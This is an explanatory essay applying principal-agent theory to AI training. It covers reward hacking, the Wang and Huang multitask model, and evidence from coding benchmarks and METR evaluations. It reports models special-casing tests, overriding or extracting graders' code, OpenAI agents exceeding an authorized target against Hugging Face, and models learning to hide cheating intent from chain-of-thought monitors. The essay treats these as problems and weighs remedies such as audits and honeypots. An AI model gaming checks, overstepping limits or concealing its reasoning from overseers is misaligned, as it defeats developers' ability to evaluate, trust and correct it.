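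Risks that affect many tasks at once don't average out in this way. If a customer's problems are much harder than the benchmark, most of the answers may fail together. The amount of computing a task needs can also be unpredictable. In a working paper on AI pricing, Dalmia warns that charging only for outcomes leaves providers with potentially catastrophic computing costs. Dalmia proposes a three-part price, adapted from long-term contracts for liquefied natural gas, in which the buyer pays some of the computing costs, an amount linked to value and a fixed charge.

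This brings back the trade-off between incentives and insurance. If the buyer covers more of the computing bill, the seller loses less money when a task runs unexpectedly long, but it also has less reason to keep the task short.

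## What happens when AI systems are trained and judged on proxies?

A buyer who pays for results still gets whatever model the AI company has trained, and the company trains its models by scoring what they do. This score is what principal-agent theory calls a performance measure. A developer who wants good software can't write down everything that makes software good, so she may reward the model whenever its code passes a set of tests.

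Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. A coding model can do this by writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers.

### How a score teaches cheating

Suppose a model's honest code passes the tests 60% of the time, and code that special-cases the tests passes 95% of the time. The model starts by cheating on 10% of attempts. If each round of training makes it imitate its own passing attempts, it cheats 15% of the time after one round, 22% after two and more than half the time after five. Over those five rounds, its pass rate rises from about 64% to 78%, but the share of attempts that pass honestly falls from 54% to 28%. On harder problems, where honest code passes only 30% of the time, the model cheats more than half the time after two rounds.

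Training can teach a model to cheat if the model cheats occasionally and scores better when it does. The model doesn't have to dislike work or want its reward, so the multitask results that depend on what a measure responds to carry over to training. If a model has limited computing for each task, rewarding one kind of work draws computing away from the others. Manipulation can raise the score without benefiting the developer, as in Baker's contract model. A benchmark that tracked usefulness may also stop tracking it once developers train on it, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

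The results that depend on risk aversion don't carry over, so noisy grading is no reason to weaken the reward. A fixed wage has no close counterpart either, because a model in this kind of training learns nothing from an attempt that nobody scores, while an employee on a fixed wage still knows how to do his job.

Testing a finished model doesn't change it. But if a developer trains twenty versions and releases the one with the highest score, she favors versions that score well by exploiting flaws in the test, even if she trained none of them on it.

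### Wang and Huang's model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the 1991 multitask model to AI. An output has N qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation scores only K of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort, B, among all N. Effort eᵢ produces gᵢ(eᵢ) units of quality i, with diminishing returns. Each unit is worth wᵢ to the developer and, if the evaluation covers that quality, adds rᵢ to the score.

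The system behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. Its weight on quality i is

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation scores it, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system follows the score instead of the developer's goal. The model applies whenever behavior fits this pattern, whether or not the system has preferences over pay.

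Suppose two qualities are each worth 1 per unit, and the evaluation scores only one of them, with a reward weight of 1. The output of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 1. The system then puts weight 1 on the scored quality and 1 − λ on the other, and divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. At λ = 0.5, the squares are 1 and 0.25, so effort splits 0.8 to 0.2. Total value is √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.342, compared with 2√0.5 ≈ 1.414 for an even split.

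| λ | Effort on the scored quality | Effort on the other | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |

A small λ does almost no harm because the two kinds of effort are equally productive at the even split, so moving a little from one to the other barely changes the total.

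The general proof compares the system's weight on each quality with the developer's. The ratio is lowest, at 1 − λ, for unscored qualities. If the system put more effort into one of these than the developer would, it would have to put more into every other quality too, and would exceed its budget. Unscored qualities therefore get too little effort.

Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index and suggest calculating it before deployment. For many reward models (which supply the score in training), a developer can compute how strongly the score responds to each quality. If human raters overvalue pleasant answers relative to accurate ones, for example, the index predicts sycophancy.

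One of their rules for reading the index is wrong. They say a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. In the example with λ = 0.5, lowering the reward weight to 0.9 gives the scored quality an index of 0.95, yet it still gets 0.78 of the budget instead of 0.5. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. The sycophancy prediction still holds because it is based on that comparison.

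### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their main result holds whenever every quality gets some effort, but much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions they start with.

If λ is zero, the system does exactly what the developer wants, so assuming that λ is positive comes close to assuming the result. Wang and Huang defend the assumption by saying that training would be useless if behavior didn't respond to evaluation. But a system could respond to scores during training by acquiring the developer's goal, and then follow that goal whether or not anyone is scoring its behavior. Even if λ is never quite zero, the table shows that the loss can be tiny, and the proof gives no reason to expect a large λ.

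One proposal is to estimate λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. A model that learned in training to flatter people might do so in both settings, in which case the estimated λ would be zero.

The proof also assumes that the evaluation leaves out some qualities. Wang and Huang attribute this to having fewer scores than qualities, but a single score can reflect many qualities. If the evaluation in the example reported only the sum √e₁ + √e₂, the system would split its effort evenly at any λ. Wang and Huang object that a single score lets the developer control only one direction of improvement, but this does no harm if it is the direction she wants. No real grader measures value perfectly, so some distortion is likely, but its size depends on how well the score matches the goal, not on how many scores the grader reports.

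Scored work displaces unscored work because the budget is fixed. With 2.5 times the budget, the unscored quality in the example would get 0.5 units of effort at λ = 0.5, as much as in the original first-best. But the system would still split its effort four to one in favor of scored work, and waste about 5% of what the larger budget could achieve.

The budget model explains why an AI system neglects some qualities better than it explains why one cheats. Every quality in the model is worth something to the developer, so it leaves out effort that only fools the grader. Special-casing a test may also take less effort than solving the problem, and if it does, a larger budget for honest work wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat. Baker's model describes this kind of reward hacking better because it allows both useful work and manipulation to raise the measure.

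### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang's second main result concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. They assume that each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and that a constant fraction α of the pairs of tools adds another. With T tools, the number of qualities is then at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2.

If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, an AI system with 10 tools has 55 qualities and one with 100 tools has 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool, each on a different quality, covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

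This follows from the assumption that α is constant, but it may not be. If each tool interacts with only five others, however many tools there are, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools. An evaluation budget that grows at the same rate can then keep up.

They also say that hacking grows more severe without limit as coverage falls, but never prove that lower coverage means more distortion. The table extends the earlier example to many equally valuable qualities, with λ = 0.5. In the middle column, each scored quality keeps a reward weight of 1. In the last column, the scored qualities share a fixed total reward.

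| Share of qualities scored | Loss if each keeps its weight | Loss if the total reward stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 71% |

When the evaluation scores 1% of the qualities and each keeps its weight, the system puts only about 4% of its effort into the scored qualities, so the others lose little. If the whole reward is concentrated on the scored qualities, they get 96% of the effort. Giving a system extra tools is therefore dangerous mainly when its entire reward depends on a shrinking part of its job.

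The middle column also contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that λ matters more when coverage is lower, which they support only with an intuition. The loss from raising λ from 0 to 0.5 is 5% at the highest coverage in the table and only 0.5% at the lowest. Wang and Huang suggest, as future work, testing whether a model does worse on unscored qualities when it has more tools.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, a system would gain by spending effort on making its output harder to evaluate, and that the developer could then be worse off with a more capable system. They compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Their argument for a threshold depends on how the gains from manipulation grow with capability, which they have not established in general.

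### Evidence from training and testing

Experiments have shown that models can learn to hack during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained three models in an environment where a model could override the code that checked its answers. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen3-8B had a hacking rate of 3% after learning from written examples and 17% after reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. On HumanEval, the models wrote the answers to visible tests directly into their code. This trick differed from the one available in training, so the models had learned more than a single loophole.

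*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compared models of different sizes after training. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights ended with a hacking rate of 8%, while models from three families with 7 or 8 billion weights ended at 45% to 50%. The researchers also probed how well each model had learned what its evaluator rewarded. The small model had learned little, and the larger ones much more. But a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions had the highest probe score and hacked less than other instruction-trained models, so learning what an evaluator rewards doesn't always lead a model to exploit it.

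Reward hacking rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models long tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluated them. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while the related DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison between the two DeepSeek models suggestive. It warns against pooling hacking rates or using them to infer an effect of model size, because tasks, prompts and training all differ. The size comparison above avoids part of this problem by using one environment, but it covers only a few models.

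Thaman also found that models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. This fits the earlier example, in which cheating spreads faster when honest work rarely succeeds, though Thaman tested the models only after training.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

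| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It considered none of the three estimates robust, and noted that the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

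High rates of misbehavior can fall. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This is strong evidence against treating any particular kind of misbehavior as incurable. It is weaker evidence about misbehavior that OpenAI hadn't thought to test, because a developer will work hardest to prevent a repeat of an incident it has just had.

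### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from its graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI found that models often state in this text that they intend to cheat, sometimes in phrases such as "Let's hack". Another model can read the text and flag these statements. But when OpenAI applied strong training pressure directly to the reasoning, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving.

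Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and admits it in its reasoning on 16 of them. The developer penalizes every admission. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by admitting less. After training, it might cheat on 10 tasks and admit it on one. Admissions have fallen by 94%, but cheating has only halved. The developer now misses nine of 10 cases, compared with four of 20 before training.

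A model's written reasoning may be informative about its hidden action only as long as the reward doesn't depend on that reasoning, because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Holmström's informativeness principle would seem to support using the reasoning in the reward, since it is evidence about a hidden action, but the principle assumes a fixed relationship between the action and the evidence.

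In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The graders can still penalize a model for exploiting its environment, and separate monitors can read the reasoning to detect misbehavior. METR counts OpenAI's refusal to train against this reasoning as a positive sign.

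AI developers can fail to follow their own stated practices. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such lapses at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It argues that accidentally training against measures meant to be kept out of training can badly mislead the people who rely on them.

A developer who keeps adjusting her training until the monitors stop raising alarms may also indirectly select the model that hides its misbehavior best. METR worries about this, and says an outside evaluator can't rule it out without deep access to the company's systems.

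Models' reasoning has become less revealing even when it is hidden from graders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Its alignment results also improved, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both trends may be real, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behavior when the model is also better at avoiding them. This fits Wang and Huang's suggestion that capable systems are harder to evaluate. It doesn't confirm their conjecture that such systems will choose to degrade the evaluation, because the evasion came mostly when testers asked for it.

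### Broader measures and weaker optimization

The simplest advice from the multitask model is to score more of what matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing evaluations had missed but staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Like the test that Astra passed, this case supports using broader measures to find and fix known problems.

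The theory supports using broad measures in training, but the developer also needs to keep some measures out of training so that she can use them to check the result. Redwood Research gives the example of honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Training on them, or on anything that closely resembles them, may teach the model to recognize tests.

Another remedy is to weaken the system's dependence on the score. In the example with two qualities and a budget of 1, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 23% to 5%. Training less on the score might weaken this dependence, and the increases in hacking after reinforcement learning give that idea some support. But the example assumes that the system always has the same amount of useful effort to allocate. In practice, a model with less training may be worse at the job, which could outweigh the benefit.

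Developers can also try to lower λ by training the goal more directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment that added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for reward hacking, deception and other behavior. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking. This is evidence that good behavior can spread beyond the situations in which it was trained, much as hacking did in *Countdown-Code*. However, the number of improved benchmarks doesn't show how much hacking remained.

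### Audits and restricted tasks

Random audits let a developer score more of the work without checking all of it. In the example with λ = 0.5, if an audit scores the neglected quality one time in five and the system can't predict when, the loss falls from about 5.1% to 3.0%. If the audited score also counts five times as much, the distortion disappears, because the two qualities then contribute equally to the average score. Unlike Ederer and colleagues' coin toss between two tasks, this audit doesn't need a risk-averse agent to work.

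Random audits are better supported by theory than by evidence. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and a model that can recognize an audit might behave well only when it expects one. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested.

Audits of developers are also beginning. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, in November 2026. Apollo will have access to training data and records to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. It has promised two public reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had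 pledged. The inspections are planned rather than random, and the reports have not yet been published.

A developer who can't measure misbehavior well can make it harder to carry out, much as an employer may ban a side business instead of paying the worker more to pass it up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company believes the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also tests this restriction directly by having its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments.

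Thaman found that exploits became more common when honest solutions were harder to find, which suggests also limiting how difficult tasks are, at least when nobody can check the work closely. Developers will be reluctant to do this because capable models are most useful on difficult tasks. Isolation can also fail, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.
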